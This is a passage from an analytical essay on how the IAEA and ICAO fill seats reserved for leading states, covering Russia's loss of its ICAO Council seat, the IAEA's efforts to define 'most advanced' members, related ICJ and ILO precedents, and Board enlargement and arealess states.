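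Poppy Khoza, who presided over the 2022 Assembly, called the situation "unprecedented". France's representative argued that countries do not ask for a second vote at home when they dislike the result of the first, according to Aviacionaldia's *Russia loses its seat on the ICAO Council* (2022). After a long discussion, the Assembly decided that Rule 60 did not apply when a single candidate had failed to win a majority. It moved the empty place to Part III, which then had fourteen places and fourteen candidates, not including Russia.

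The Council again recommended eleven Part I places for 2025, in ICAO's *Supporting Documentation for the Election of Member States* (2024). The Assembly agreed, the same eleven states stood, and the same problem arose again. This time ICAO's minutes record the argument in detail.

The director of ICAO's legal bureau repeated the advice the Assembly had received in 2022. He pointed out that Rule 60 refers to unsuccessful "Contracting States" in the plural, while only one state had been unsuccessful, and that the rules elsewhere use the singular for one state. He added that the Assembly had set a *maximum* of eleven places, so it had not committed to filling all of them.

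On the wording alone, Russia had the stronger case. A plural in a procedural rule normally covers the singular. Otherwise, Russia would have been entitled to another ballot if a second candidate had also failed, and it is hard to see why a second failure should matter. The argument about the maximum has a bigger flaw. The Assembly always fixes a maximum under Rule 55, so if a maximum meant that places could stay empty, the provision for further ballots would never apply.

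A better practical argument against Russia's reading was that, with one candidate and one empty place, the Assembly would have had to keep voting until Russia won or gave up, however often a majority refused to elect it. Another ballot could also have changed the result. Russia had 87 supporters and would have won if six other states had changed their minds, or if eleven of its opponents had left the room, which would have lowered the requirement to 87.

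The president of the 2025 Assembly followed the decision of 2022. Russia objected that the earlier decision was not supposed to set a precedent. According to ICAO's account of the 2022 decision, however, that condition applied to the transfer of the empty place, not to the interpretation of Rule 60. Belarus and Eritrea supported Russia, while France and the United Kingdom supported the president. Russia appealed against his ruling, but the Assembly upheld it by a show of hands. Because the members make the final decision on their own rules, a state that cannot win a majority in the election will usually struggle to win one on a point of procedure.

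Russia, which was about to stand in Part II, then asked to move the empty place there. The legal director replied that Part II had to follow Part I immediately, and that other states would need a fair chance to stand for an additional place. The president proposed to deal with the place after Part II. Russia made another appeal, which it also lost. Eritrea's delegate complained that the procedure was eroding the Convention by marginalising states active in aviation.

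In Part II, thirteen states competed for twelve places, and Russia's vote dropped from 87 to 62. The same 184 states voted in both parts, so at least 25 of them supported Russia in Part I but not in Part II. One likely reason is that no ballot in Part II could contain more than twelve names, so a state that voted for Russia had to leave out at least one of the others. The extra place would have removed that problem, but even if Russia had kept all 87 of its Part I votes, it would still have been six short.

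The Assembly again moved the empty place to Part III, raising the number there from thirteen to fourteen. Fifteen states stood, and only Russia, with 63 votes, lost. Belize won with the fewest votes, 139, and would have lost if the same votes had been cast for thirteen places. The place the Assembly had set aside for a state of chief importance in air transport therefore went, in effect, to Belize, which had never sat on the Council before.

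Russia's defeats in Parts II and III also make it difficult to explain the result as a disagreement about the term "chief importance". Argentina, Australia and China lost in Part I in 1947 but won seats in another part the same year. Russia lost in all three parts, and by much wider margins in Parts II and III, where its importance in air transport was not the test.

### Election compared with designation

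Russia allows the clearest comparison of the two agencies because it has faced both procedures since 2022 and kept its seat only at the IAEA. The IAEA Board had to judge Russia's nuclear technology, while delegates to the ICAO Assembly had only to choose whether to vote for Russia in a secret ballot.

The leading states also have far more control over the result at the IAEA than at ICAO. Designated members of the IAEA Board need at most five votes from other governors to renew their designations. In the 2025 ICAO election, each of the eleven Part I candidates would have needed 82 more votes even if all eleven had voted for one another.

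Removing a state is also easier at ICAO because members do not have to replace it with another state of chief importance. IAEA governors who drop a state have to name another in its place, as they did when they replaced South Africa with Egypt in 1977. ICAO's members withheld their votes from Russia and gave the place to a different part of the Council, so they did not have to argue that another country was more important in air transport than Russia.

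The Egyptian case is also a reason not to exaggerate the contrast with the IAEA. Designation by the IAEA Board protects a state's seat only while most governors apply the technical test honestly or at least leave the existing list alone. At ICAO, a state needs votes from more than half of the states voting, however capable it is.

The votes in the Assembly show how widely acceptable each country is to the others, so they don't rank countries by capability either. In 2025 Brazil came first in Part I with 167 votes, eleven more than the United States, though it clearly didn't matter more to world air transport.

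Losing an ICAO election affects a state for longer than losing a one-year designation, because the Council normally serves for three years. Russia did not regain a seat when the Council grew from 36 to 40 members in 2026, and it is not among the 40 members listed in Thome's *Ethiopia, Indonesia, Oman and Türkiye elected to ICAO Council* (2026). The Council had recommended electing the four new members under Part III, and Ethiopia, Türkiye, Oman and Indonesia won the November vote (allAfrica, *Ethiopia Wins Seat On Expanded UN Aviation Council With 133 Votes*, 2026). The ten Part I states now make up a quarter of the Council, down from 31% before 2022, when there were eleven. The Assembly will next elect the whole Council in 2028, when Russia can stand again.

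## Who decides what "most advanced" and "chief importance" mean

One country may run more reactors than another but mine no uranium, while a third may have few reactors but excellent laboratories. Ranking the three requires choosing what to measure and how much each measure should count. The IAEA's founders left both choices to the outgoing Board, and ICAO's left them to the Assembly.

IAEA members spent almost thirty years trying to agree on a more definite meaning of "most advanced". They drew up a list of about seventy indicators but never agreed on how to combine them.

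### The search for a single measure

During the 1969 enlargement talks, Belgium argued that general technological advancement was not enough. It proposed three categories of seats, according to VCDNP. One was based on installed nuclear generating capacity and another on activity in the fuel cycle, which runs from mining uranium to handling spent fuel. The third was for states with "manifold interests in or contribution to nuclear technology" for economic, social and scientific development.

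With separate categories, members would not have had to decide how many reactors were equivalent to one enrichment plant. But they would still have had to agree on how many seats to give each category, which is much the same problem. The "manifold interests" category was so broad that almost any country with a research programme could have claimed a place in it.

Spain's plan of June 1982, given in full in the IAEA's *Amendment of Article VI.A.2 of the Statute* (1982), would have left far less room for argument. The Board would have designated the members in each area that had the greatest nuclear generating capacity at the end of the preceding year, according to information "available to and verified by the Agency". Anyone with a table of reactors could have checked the result. Governors would have had to agree on a number that determined how many seats each area got, but not on which countries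 were the most advanced.

A formula based on generating capacity would have left out much of nuclear technology. Australia had held a designated seat since 1957 because of its uranium and its research, but it had no power reactors and would have scored zero. More awkwardly, South Africa would have regained a designated seat during apartheid, only a few years after the Board had replaced it with Egypt, because it connected Africa's first power reactor to the grid in 1984.

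Spain also stood to gain, since it had reactors operating and more under construction but no designated seat. Sweden was in a similar position. In February 1982 its governor told the Board that Sweden's advancement entitled it to a designated seat, and that the Board should apply Article VI as it stood, "not in accordance with tradition". The demand was reasonable, but without an agreed measure Sweden could not prove its case, and the Board did not have to explain why it disagreed.

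Governments tended to recommend criteria on which they did well. In a 1977 debate about the elected seats, the United States wanted technological advancement and financial support for the Agency to count alongside geography. Niger answered that it would be absurd if the regions with the principal uranium producers could not make themselves heard. Bangladesh accused the Americans of inventing a definition of fair geographical distribution that "relied on abundance of technical knowledge".

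In 1988 an informal working group under a Brazilian chairman compared six ways of dividing the Board's seats among the areas:

- the number of member states;
- population;
- the level of nuclear power development;
- nuclear research capability;
- production of source material;
- assessed financial contributions.

Each factor would have produced a very different Board. Population favoured Asia, for example, while nuclear power development favoured Europe and North America. The group's report concluded that the comparison showed "the futility of adopting any single factor" as the standard for an ideal Board. That was a fair conclusion about dividing seats among regions, but a single measure could still be useful for ranking individual states. The General Conference's committee responded by recommending another working group (IAEA, *Revision of Article VI of the Statute as a Whole*, 1988).

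### Marks from experts

If one measure is too narrow, several can be added together. Three senior nuclear scientists had already tried this in 1977, when Bertrand Goldschmidt of France, Wolf Häfele of West Germany and Walter Marshall of the United Kingdom assessed countries' qualifications for designation. Three other experts, Aamodt, Binner and Böhm, extended the scheme in 1989 and took suggestions from countries competing for designation. Belgium circulated the result in 1995, and the IAEA attached it to that year's report on Article VI.

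The experts divided nuclear technology into seven subjects and gave each a weight:

- nuclear energy production and industrial capability, 7;
- the fuel cycle, 7;
- nuclear safety and radiation protection, 5;
- nuclear research, 5;
- contribution to international collaboration, 3;
- other applications, such as medicine and agriculture, 3;
- production of natural uranium, 1.

An assessor gives a country a mark out of 7 for each subject and multiplies it by that subject's weight. The weights add up to 31, so the highest possible total is 217. Under the guidelines, assessors should treat countries whose totals differ only slightly as essentially equal.

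Uranium mining received surprisingly little weight. Even the world's largest producer could earn only 7 of the 217 points for it, about 3%, although it is the only activity that Article VI expressly mentions. The negotiators of 1956 had thought it important enough for two seats of its own. The experts may have had good technical reasons, since mining uranium takes less nuclear expertise than enriching it. But they changed the balance of the original formula, and a government with large mines and few reactors could have objected that the Statute gave them no authority to do so.

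The rule about near-equal totals is more helpful. It allows for the marks being rough judgements, and it could justify letting several West European states take turns in one designated seat. If Belgium, Finland, the Netherlands and Switzerland had nearly the same totals, rotation would be a sensible way to treat them equally. The rule would not justify leaving out a country with a clearly higher total, as South Korea might well have had.

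The Board's published notices contain no marks, so outsiders cannot tell whether the scheme affected any designation. By 1994 several members were frustrated by this. In comments attached to the IAEA's *Article VI of the Statute* (1994), Chile complained that the criteria were "vague and lack transparency". That June the Board asked a working group whether the practice of designating members alphabetically conformed to Article VI. Some members of the group wanted the criteria spelled out, while others thought the system had worked for a long time and was better left alone.

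Carlito Aleta, the head of the Philippines' nuclear research institute, drew up another set of criteria, which the Philippine ambassador submitted in April 1995. Aleta excluded the ability to make nuclear weapons because the Agency deals with peaceful uses. He also suggested that a country should count as advanced only if it complied with agreements such as the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT). The ambassador went further and proposed that only parties to the NPT, or to a comparable multilateral regime, should sit on the Board. India, a designated member since 1957, had refused to join the NPT.

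### About seventy indicators

In June 1995 the Board gave the problem to an expert group that was open to all members. Two successive Japanese ambassadors, Akao and Ikeda, chaired it. The group's list, published in the IAEA's *Article VI of the Statute* (1997), had seven criteria and about seventy indicators. The group marked each indicator as countable, answerable with a yes, a no or some other grade, or hardly measurable.

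| Criterion | Example of a countable indicator | Example of a yes/no or graded indicator |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear reactors | Total generating capacity | Ability to design and build reactors |
| Source material and the fuel cycle | Annual capacity to produce enriched uranium | Ability to treat radioactive waste |
| Radiation protection and nuclear safety | None | An effective, independent regulator |
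| Research and development | Number of nuclear patents | An internationally recognised programme |
| Nuclear applications | Quantity of radioisotopes produced | Use of nuclear techniques in medicine |
| International collaboration | Number of foreign trainees received | None |
| Safeguards and non-proliferation | None | Membership of the NPT |

The group judged that two indicators, commitment to the peaceful uses of nuclear energy and commitment to universal nuclear disarmament, were difficult to measure in their existing form.

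Even the countable indicators could produce different rankings. The list included a country's total generating capacity, its capacity per person and the nuclear share of its electricity. The United States has the most capacity, but France gets a much larger share of its electricity from reactors. A small country with two or three reactors can rank high on the ratios but low on total capacity. Better statistics cannot settle whether "most advanced" means having the largest programme or relying most heavily on nuclear technology, because that depends on what the Statute means.

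The yes/no indicators had a different weakness. The Board needs to separate the tenth most advanced country from the eleventh, and these indicators do little to help because most countries with a serious claim to a designated seat have a regulator, train their staff and use radioisotopes in hospitals. The indicators can separate Japan from a country with no nuclear programme, but that difference is already clear without them.

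The experts disagreed about whether to include financial contributions to the Agency and the entire criterion on safeguards and non-proliferation, so they put question marks beside both. When the Board discussed the list in June 1997, Italy asked to remove the question mark beside financial contributions, and India wanted to delete the non-proliferation criterion. An addendum to the IAEA's *Article VI of the Statute* (1997) records the debate.

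India had an obvious interest in the outcome, but its argument was good. Some parties to the NPT had very advanced nuclear programmes and others had none, so membership did not show how advanced a state was. India also pointed out that none of the nuclear-weapon states had concluded a comprehensive safeguards agreement, another of the indicators, although they were surely among the most advanced. A state's record on non-proliferation may be a good reason to keep it off a body that judges other states' compliance, but that would be a separate condition for a seat, and Article VI does not contain it. India was less consistent when it proposed keeping the indicator for commitment to universal nuclear disarmament. That commitment has no more to do with technical advancement than NPT membership does, and the experts did not know how to measure it.

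Egypt, which had research facilities but no power reactors, proposed adding fuel-cycle laboratories, pilot plants and radiation sources. Two East European delegations stressed how many countries in their region had advanced programmes, and the European Union made a similar claim for its members and associates. These claims could all have been correct, because the delegations were using different measures.

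### How weights can reverse a ranking

The expert group's indicators had a fair amount of support, but the group could not agree on their weights. The Board's chairman thought such agreement might be neither necessary nor possible, and proposed that governors use the list as guidelines. Morocco suggested using all the criteria and indicators without weighting them.

A list without weights gives every item the same weight, so it isn't a neutral solution. If governors counted indicators, the thirteen for nuclear applications would matter more than twice as much as the five for nuclear power plants. The result would depend on how finely the experts had happened to divide each subject.

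Suppose three states compete for one designated seat. State A has a large reactor industry and no uranium, state C has large mines and a broad programme in medicine and agriculture, and state B is in between. The table gives each state a mark from 0 to 7 in the seven subjects of the 1989 scheme.

| Subject | Weight in the 1989 scheme | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy production and industry | 7 | 7 | 4 | 2 |
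| Fuel cycle | 7 | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| Safety and radiation protection | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Research | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| International collaboration | 3 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Other applications | 3 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Uranium production | 1 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| **Total with the 1989 weights** | | **153** | **133** | **118** |
| **Total with equal weights** | | **27** | **29** | **32** |

With the 1989 weights, A's total is 7×7 + 7×6 + 5×5 + 5×5 + 3×2 + 3×2 + 1×0 = 153, and A comes first by a wide margin. With equal weights, the assessors add up the same marks, and the order of the three countries is exactly reversed.

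Changing one weight can change the winner. If the assessors raise the weight of uranium production from 1 to 7 and leave the others alone, A still has 153 points, B has 151 and C has 160, which moves C from last place to first. The text is unclear, and there are respectable arguments for and against this weight. One government could defend it by pointing to the special mention of source materials in Article VI, and State A's government could reply that mining is the least advanced item on the list.

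A state that scores higher than its rivals on every criterion would rank above them under any set of positive weights, which is why few people would dispute that the United States belongs among the ten most advanced members. The weights decide the outcome lower down the ranking, where countries have different strengths and a seat is at stake. Governments choosing weights can easily work out which ones would favour their own country, so it is not surprising that the expert group failed at this point.

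China opposed using the list even as guidelines, since members had not reached consensus on it. The Philippines would have accepted it immediately, despite its imperfections, if everyone observed it in practice. Morocco noted that the Board could settle the designation criteria by itself, without amending the Statute. But the chairman had tied the list to an enlargement of the Board and a new assignment of states to areas, on the understanding that no part would apply until the enlargement took effect. Members could not agree on the whole package, so the guidelines failed too.

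The package would also have removed the worldwide group of "most advanced" members. Under the amendment that Canada submitted, the Board would have designated members "on the basis of advancement" in nuclear technology, within a fixed number of seats for each area. Governors would no longer have had to decide that a Belgian or Finnish programme was among the ten best in the world, though they would still have had to choose between countries in the same area.

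### Statistics and votes at ICAO

ICAO has plenty of data that could help delegates judge a state's importance in air transport. Under Article 67 of the Chicago Convention, states must ensure that their international airlines send the organisation traffic reports, cost statistics and financial statements. ICAO publishes statistics based on such data, and any delegation can consult them before an election.

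ICAO's published election rules do not require traffic figures, set a minimum amount of traffic or instruct delegates to follow a ranking, so any statistics that delegates use are only advisory. No official verifies that a candidate for Part I is of chief importance in air transport before its name goes on the ballot.

Delegates could judge a country's "importance in air transport" by the traffic its airlines carry, the number of passengers using its airports or the aircraft its companies build. Airlines from the United Arab Emirates (UAE) carry far more international traffic than Italy's, yet Italy has a Part I place and the UAE did not stand for one in 2022 or 2025. This result does not match a ranking by airline traffic, but the rules allow it because the Assembly can choose only among the candidates and no rule obliges it to use airline traffic as the test.

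The test for Part II has the same problem. The Assembly is supposed to elect states that make "the largest contribution" to facilities for international air navigation, such as radar, radio beacons and control centres. A delegate could compare how much each state spends, how much airspace it controls or how many foreign flights it serves. A country responsible for a huge area of ocean might rank high on airspace even if it has few airports. Because the ballot is secret, nobody can check which measure, if any, a delegation used.

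### The largest ship-owning nations

In 1960 the International Court of Justice (ICJ) had to interpret a similar formula. The Inter-Governmental Maritime Consultative Organization, the United Nations shipping agency now called the International Maritime Organization, had a Maritime Safety Committee of fourteen members. The organization's Assembly elected them from the states with an important interest in maritime safety, and at least eight had to be "the largest ship-owning nations".

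Before the first election, in January 1959, delegates received a working paper that ranked the members by gross registered tonnage, according to the ICJ's *Summaries of Judgments, Advisory Opinions and Orders*. This tonnage is a measure of the total volume of the ships on a country's register. Liberia was third and Panama eighth. The Assembly passed over both and elected France and West Germany, which were ninth and tenth.

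Much of the Liberian and Panamanian fleet belonged to Americans, Greeks and other foreigners, who had registered their ships there to save on taxes and wages. The traditional shipping countries argued that a nation does not own ships just because they fly its flag. If the Assembly had counted only ships that belonged to a country's own citizens and companies, Liberia and Panama would have ranked far below the top eight. The traditional shipping countries also argued that the word "elected" allowed the Assembly to refuse states without a genuine interest in maritime safety.

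The Assembly asked the ICJ whether the committee had been set up in accordance with the organisation's convention. The judges answered, by nine votes to five, that it had not. Their advisory opinion, *Constitution of the Maritime Safety Committee of the Inter-Governmental Maritime Consultative Organization* (1960), treated "largest ship-owning nations" as an objective test that left the Assembly no discretion over which states qualified. The Assembly still had to hold an election, but for these eight seats it had to elect the states that met the test. Members also needed an important interest in maritime safety, but the Assembly could not reject the largest ship-owning nations on that ground because they necessarily had such an interest.

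The judges chose registered tonnage as the measure. They relied on the ordinary meaning of the words in their context and found support in the drafting history. Tonnage figures were also available and easy to compare, and the convention already used tonnage in its conditions for entry into force. Tracing each ship to its real owners would have been much harder, since one company may own a ship through several other companies in different countries.

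President Klaestad and Judge Moreno Quintana dissented. Klaestad read the article as requiring a state to have both an important interest in maritime safety and a large fleet. Moreno Quintana thought registration alone did not prove ownership, and looked for a genuine link between a ship's owner and its flag.

The majority had the better reading of a badly chosen phrase, because the guarantee of eight seats would have meant very little if the Assembly could reject any large shipping nation for lacking an interest in safety. But Moreno Quintana had identified a real weakness in the measure. Although registrations are easy to count, a government can manipulate the ranking by charging low fees and taxes to attract them, without its own people buying or operating a single ship.

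The organisation's Assembly accepted the opinion and elected a new committee in 1961, this time with Liberia on it. An amendment adopted in 1974 opened the committee to every member, which made the ranking unnecessary.

The wording of the IAEA Statute is close to the phrase that the International Court of Justice interpreted in 1960. Under Article VI, the outgoing Board "shall designate" the members "most advanced" in nuclear technology, and the article does not mention their popularity or foreign policy. By the Court's reasoning, the Board has a legal duty to apply the technical test, and its choice of Egypt over South Africa in 1977 would have been hard to defend before the Court.

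Even so, judges could not settle a dispute over IAEA designations as they did for the shipping agency, because nuclear programmes, unlike ships, have no common unit of size. A court could probably reject a designation that was clearly wrong by every reasonable measure, but it would have no legal basis for choosing between A, B and C in the example above. Article XVII of the Statute allows the General Conference or the Board to ask the ICJ for an advisory opinion, with the UN General Assembly's authorisation. Neither has asked for one about designations.

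The opinion would be less useful to a state that failed to win a Part I seat at ICAO, because the Assembly only has to give states of chief importance "adequate representation" as a group. The shipping convention used the same phrase for the committee's remaining six seats, but set a strict rule for the first eight.

### India and the states of chief industrial importance

The founders of the International Labour Organization (ILO) faced the same difficulty forty years before the shipping case. Under the Treaty of Versailles of 1919, eight of the twelve government representatives on the ILO's Governing Body came from the members "of chief industrial importance". If members disagreed about which states qualified, the Council of the League of Nations would decide.

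India was not on the first list and protested. The committee that organised the ILO's first conference had compared countries on a mixture of totals and ratios, including the size of the industrial workforce and the amount of mechanical power per person. The ratios put India at a disadvantage. It had millions of industrial workers and one of the longest railway networks in the world, but these looked much smaller when the committee divided them by India's population or area. Similarly, how the United States and France rank in nuclear energy depends on whether one counts total capacity or the nuclear share of electricity.

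India took its complaint to the League's Council, which settled the matter in September 1922. The new list consisted of Belgium, Canada, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan and the United Kingdom, with Canada and India replacing Denmark and Switzerland.

India succeeded partly because it could appeal to a body other than the one that had left it out. That body, the League's Council, was not fully neutral, since several governments on it had seats of their own to protect, but it had to consider India's case and give an answer. Sweden could not make such an appeal in 1982, because the Board that ignored its claim to a designated seat was also responsible for judging that claim.

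After the League disappeared, the ILO kept the category and made the procedure more permanent. Article 7 of its constitution requires an impartial committee to examine all questions about the selection of the states of chief industrial importance. The Governing Body then decides, and a state that disagrees can appeal to the ILO's annual conference, where every member is represented. The current list remains in force while the appeal is pending. This procedure gives an excluded state a hearing, which the IAEA Statute does not, but it does not produce an agreed definition of industrial importance.

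The number of states in the category later rose to ten, with India still among them. In 1986 the ILO's conference adopted an amendment to abolish their reserved seats. Under the ILO's constitution, two-thirds of all members must accept an amendment, including at least five of the ten. For decades, too few of the ten accepted this one.

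## Amending the seat rules and the states left out

The ILO's states of chief industrial importance have a veto over amendments, and no group of states at the IAEA or ICAO has a similar one. Even so, a 1999 IAEA amendment that would enlarge the Board from 35 to 43 seats is still not in force, and ICAO took almost ten years to add four seats to its Council.

### How an amendment takes effect

Any IAEA member can propose an amendment to the Statute by submitting the text at least ninety days before the General Conference. The Board comments on the text, and the General Conference can approve it by a two-thirds majority of those voting. Two-thirds of all members must then accept it, usually after their parliament or cabinet agrees. Once they have, the amendment binds every member, including those that voted against it or never replied.

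ICAO's procedure is similar. The Assembly approves an amendment by a two-thirds vote, and at least two-thirds of the member states must ratify it. But the Assembly fixes the required number of ratifications when it adopts the amendment, and that number doesn't change if more states join later. Under Article 94 of the Chicago Convention, an amendment applies only to the states that have ratified it. But the Council cannot have 40 members for some states and 36 for others, so in practice all of them work with the new number.

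An IAEA amendment needs acceptance by two-thirds of the members, so the required number rises by two for every three states that join. A government that does nothing has the same effect as one that refuses. Growth makes an amendment harder to bring into force whenever fewer than two-thirds of the new members accept it. Suppose an agency has 90 members and 58 acceptances, two short of the 60 it needs. If 30 more states join, it needs 80. The amendment takes effect if 22 of the new members accept it, but if only ten do, it is 12 acceptances short. According to VCDNP, the number of acceptances needed at the IAEA rose from 96 in 2007 to 120 in 2025.

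### Two more elected seats in 1961

The first Board had ten elected seats. Seven were reserved for particular areas, and states from any area could compete for the other three, the "floating" seats. South Africa later told the Board that the twelve states that drafted the formula had an unwritten understanding that two floating seats would go to Latin America and one to Africa and the Middle East, which were then a single area. Some governments did not feel bound by it. In 1957 the floating seats went to Guatemala, Peru and Turkey. Morocco lost, which left Egypt with the only elected seat for Africa and the Middle East.

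In 1960 the General Conference asked the Board for an amendment to improve the representation of Africa and the Middle East. South Africa proposed two more elected seats. Argentina preferred two more designated seats, one for Africa and the Middle East and one for Latin America, which would have let Argentina and Brazil hold designated seats at the same time. The Soviet Union wanted to divide the whole Board equally among socialist, capitalist and neutral countries, but never put forward a text. Iraq and Mexico then revised the South African plan to give three elected seats to Latin America and three to the area of Africa and the Middle East. Canada said it would vote in favour "without enthusiasm", and only Argentina opposed the plan on the Board.

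The General Conference adopted this amendment by acclamation in 1961, and at the same session again failed to elect an African candidate. India's governor called this "somewhat amazing, to put it mildly". The United Kingdom suggested that two African states join the Board's discussions without a vote. Some governors objected to "second-class membership", but Ghana and Tunisia accepted. They took their places in 1962, after another election in which no African state won a seat.

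The amendment entered into force early in 1963, and Congo and Morocco both held elected seats that autumn. The quota in the Statute bound the General Conference, which had been free to ignore the earlier unwritten understanding.

### From five most advanced members to nine

The NPT opened for signature in 1968. It obliged states without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA inspections of all their nuclear material, and many of them wanted more influence over the Board, which would supervise the inspectors. A conference of these states recommended a broader Board in 1968.

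The Board set up a committee, which had eight competing plans by February 1970. Governors could not agree either, so they sent five texts to the General Conference without recommending any of them. Two had serious support:

- A plan backed by the Western states and many others raised the number of "most advanced" members from five to nine, abolished the three seats for uranium producers and technical assistance, and provided 22 elected seats.
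- The Soviet plan kept the number of "most advanced" members at five and limited the Board to 31. The Soviet Union argued that developing countries would have more weight on a smaller Board.

Czechoslovakia complained that the first plan gave Western Europe too many permanent seats. Poland, Hungary and Czechoslovakia asked the General Conference to reduce the nine designated seats to seven, but the Conference approved the first plan by 54 votes to 9, with 13 abstentions. As the East Europeans had predicted, Western Europe benefited when the amendment entered into force in June 1973, with West Germany and Italy taking designated seats.

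The designated states as a group nevertheless fell from 13 seats to 12, while the elected members rose from 12 to 22. Africa became a separate area with four guaranteed elected seats, and the Middle East joined South Asia in a single area. The plan succeeded because it offered something to both the developing countries and the industrial countries that lacked a designated seat. No later increase in elected seats has taken effect.

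### A designated seat for China

The People's Republic of China joined the Agency in 1984. The Board recommended, "unanimously and even without any discussion", raising the number of "most advanced" members from nine to ten, and the General Conference agreed the same year. By then members had been arguing about additional elected seats for seven years. Canada questioned whether it was proper to return to the question of elected seats so soon after the Board had agreed to add a designated one.

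China got its seat in 1984, although the amendment took more than five years to enter into force. The old formula already left room for a thirteenth designated member. In 1973 the nine most advanced members had probably included India, so three areas had none of the nine and needed a seat of their own: Latin America, Africa, and South East Asia and the Pacific. If governors placed China among the nine and counted India as the most advanced member in the Middle East and South Asia, four areas needed their own seat, which made thirteen in total, the same number as under the amended text. The Board does not publish which members qualify in which way, so it would not have had to tell India that India had dropped out of the nine.

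States easily agreed on the seat for China because it had one obvious claimant and displaced no other state. An additional elected seat had dozens of possible claimants, and states in each area feared that a concession to another area would reduce their own share of the Board.

### The blocking third

Bangladesh, Egypt, Libya, Nigeria and Pakistan had opened the argument in 1977 by proposing five more elected seats, three for Africa and two for the Middle East and South Asia. Africa then had 25 of the Agency's 109 members but only 15% of the seats on the Board. Pakistan calculated that a state in these two areas waited more than nine years on average for a seat, compared with less than six elsewhere. The United Kingdom doubted that a larger Board would work efficiently.

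The designated states also had a voting interest in the size of the Board. Decisions that need a two-thirds majority include the budget and the appointment of a Director General, and a group with more than a third of the votes, a "blocking third", can defeat them. On the Board of 34, a blocking third was twelve votes, and there were exactly twelve designated members. Five more elected seats would have raised it to 14. In 1978 the sponsors reduced their request to two seats, but on a Board of 36 a blocking third would still have been 13, so the designated members could no longer have blocked a decision on their own.

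Belgium raised the point openly in 1985, when Spain proposed a Board of 44. Belgium supported the plan partly because it preserved the blocking third, without which "no proposal for revision had any chance of success". In VCDNP's account, Belgium did not specify whose third it meant. The plan had 20 designated members, more than the 15 votes needed to block a proposal. The two North American states, eleven West European states, Japan and Australia would have had exactly 15. The same group has twelve seats on the IAEA's listed Board for 2025–26, again exactly the number needed. Belgium probably meant the Western states, since they vote together far more often than a designated group that includes China, India and Russia.

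The table shows how each amendment changed the position of the designated states. Egypt supplied the first three membership figures in 1983, and the figure of 180 comes from NEI Magazine's *IAEA wraps annual conference with key nuclear resolutions*.

| Board | Designated seats | Designated share | Votes that block a two-thirds decision | Members of the Agency | Share of members on the Board |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
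| 1957 | 13 of 23 | 57% | 8 | 60 | 38% |
| 1963 | 13 of 25 | 52% | 9 | 75 | 33% |
| 1973 | 12 of 34 | 35% | 12 | 103 | 33% |
| 2025 | 13 of 35 | 37% | 12 | 180 | 19% |
| If the 1999 text takes effect | 18 of 43 | 42% | 15 | 180 | 24% |

The designated states have always been able to block a two-thirds decision by all voting together, while an ordinary member's chance of sitting on the Board has fallen by half. In survey replies that the IAEA published in 1994, Algeria asked for a Board that included at least a third of the members, which would mean 60 seats with today's membership. Argentina replied that 35 seats was practically the most the Board could have and still work efficiently. This view suited Argentina, which had been on the Board in 1957, 1963 and 1973 and had little to gain from extra seats for other areas.

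The United States argued against a larger Board in more detail in 1987, warning that 44 members would find it harder to reach consensus, that the chair would have too many governments to consult, and that the Board might turn from an executive body into a legislative one. These are reasonable concerns, especially for a body that may have to decide quickly whether a state is hiding nuclear material. But the United States would have kept its seat on a Board of any size, so other member states would have gone without seats to keep the Board efficient.

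### The amendment of 1999

In 1997 the Board chairman proposed a package that included a Board of 41, but it failed against rival texts from Morocco and from Sudan, which acted for the African group. Japan tried again in 1998 with a proposal for six additional seats, and the Arab members asked for seven. On 1 October 1999 the General Conference approved eight, in a text that would give the Board 18 designated and 25 elected members.

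The amendment also fixes the number of designated seats for each area, so the size of the Board would no longer depend on where the leading states are. Latin America would have two, so Argentina and Brazil could stop taking turns. The Far East would have three, which would leave room for South Korea alongside China and Japan.

Five of the amendment's eight new seats would be designated, leaving only three more elected seats for states outside the designated group. The United States pointed to the amendment in reply to Iran's complaint about quasi-permanent members, yet it would raise the designated share of seats from 37% to 42%.

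Governments have been slow to accept the amendment. VCDNP counts 60 acceptances by 2017, 62 by 2019, 64 by 2023 and 68 by 2025, when the amendment needed 120 to enter into force. Acceptances rose by an average of one a year between 2017 and 2025, while the required number has been rising by four every three years. If both trends continued, the amendment would never enter into force. If acceptances instead rose by two a year, as they did from 2023 to 2025, and the required number kept rising at the same rate, it would take almost eighty years. The amendment was still not in force in September 2026.

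To take effect, the amendment needs not only more acceptances but also a list that places every member in one of the eight areas. The Board must adopt the list and the General Conference must confirm it, each by 90% of those voting.

### The states without an area

The Statute lists eight areas but does not assign countries to them. Each area group decides which states to admit, and the IAEA's secretariat cannot overrule it. A group can reject a neighbour's application or never answer it. Since the General Conference elects Board members by area, a state that no group has admitted cannot be elected. Diplomats call such member states "arealess".

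The chairman in 1997 argued that leaving a member out of every area was incompatible with the sovereign equality of members, because Article VI assumes that every member is in an area. His draft list, in an IAEA document, assigned states by geographical proximity and put Israel in the Middle East and South Asia. To reassure Israel's neighbours, he proposed that Israel make a statement that the Board would treat as an undertaking not to seek a seat for four years after the package took effect. Israel expected the same treatment as the other members of the group.

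In July 1998 Kuwait wrote on behalf of the Arab members that they would not accept Israel in the Middle East and South Asia area before there was "a just, comprehensive and permanent peace", but could accept any other solution. Morocco's ambassador had made a related argument in 1996, when he held up South Africa's return to the African group after apartheid as an example for Israel. The comparison implied that Israel had to change its conduct before its neighbours would admit it, a condition the Statute does not set for belonging to an area.

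Slovenia's compromise of June 1999 made the amendment acceptable to both sides. It raised the majority for the list from two-thirds to 90% and required consensus within any area affected by a later change. The chairman's 1997 draft list had 125 states, including 15 Arab ones. If all 125 had voted, 13 votes against would have been enough to reject a list, so the Arab states could have blocked one alone. On the Board, four votes out of 35 are enough. Israel got a rule that the amendment could not take effect while any member lacked an area, and the Arab states got the power to reject any list that placed Israel among them. With both safeguards, the amendment can hardly enter into force until the dispute over Israel's placement is over.

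When VCDNP's researcher asked governments whether a draft list existed, some said the existence of one would be too sensitive, and others said there were several.

Israel is the hardest case but far from the only one. In 2023 Kazakhstan circulated the names of 17 arealess states. A later paper by the Group of Friends of Arealess States, which campaigns on their behalf, proposed a place for each of them:

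| Area | Arealess states the group would place there |
|---|---|
| South East Asia and the Pacific | Brunei, Fiji, Palau, Papua New Guinea, Samoa, Tonga, Vanuatu |
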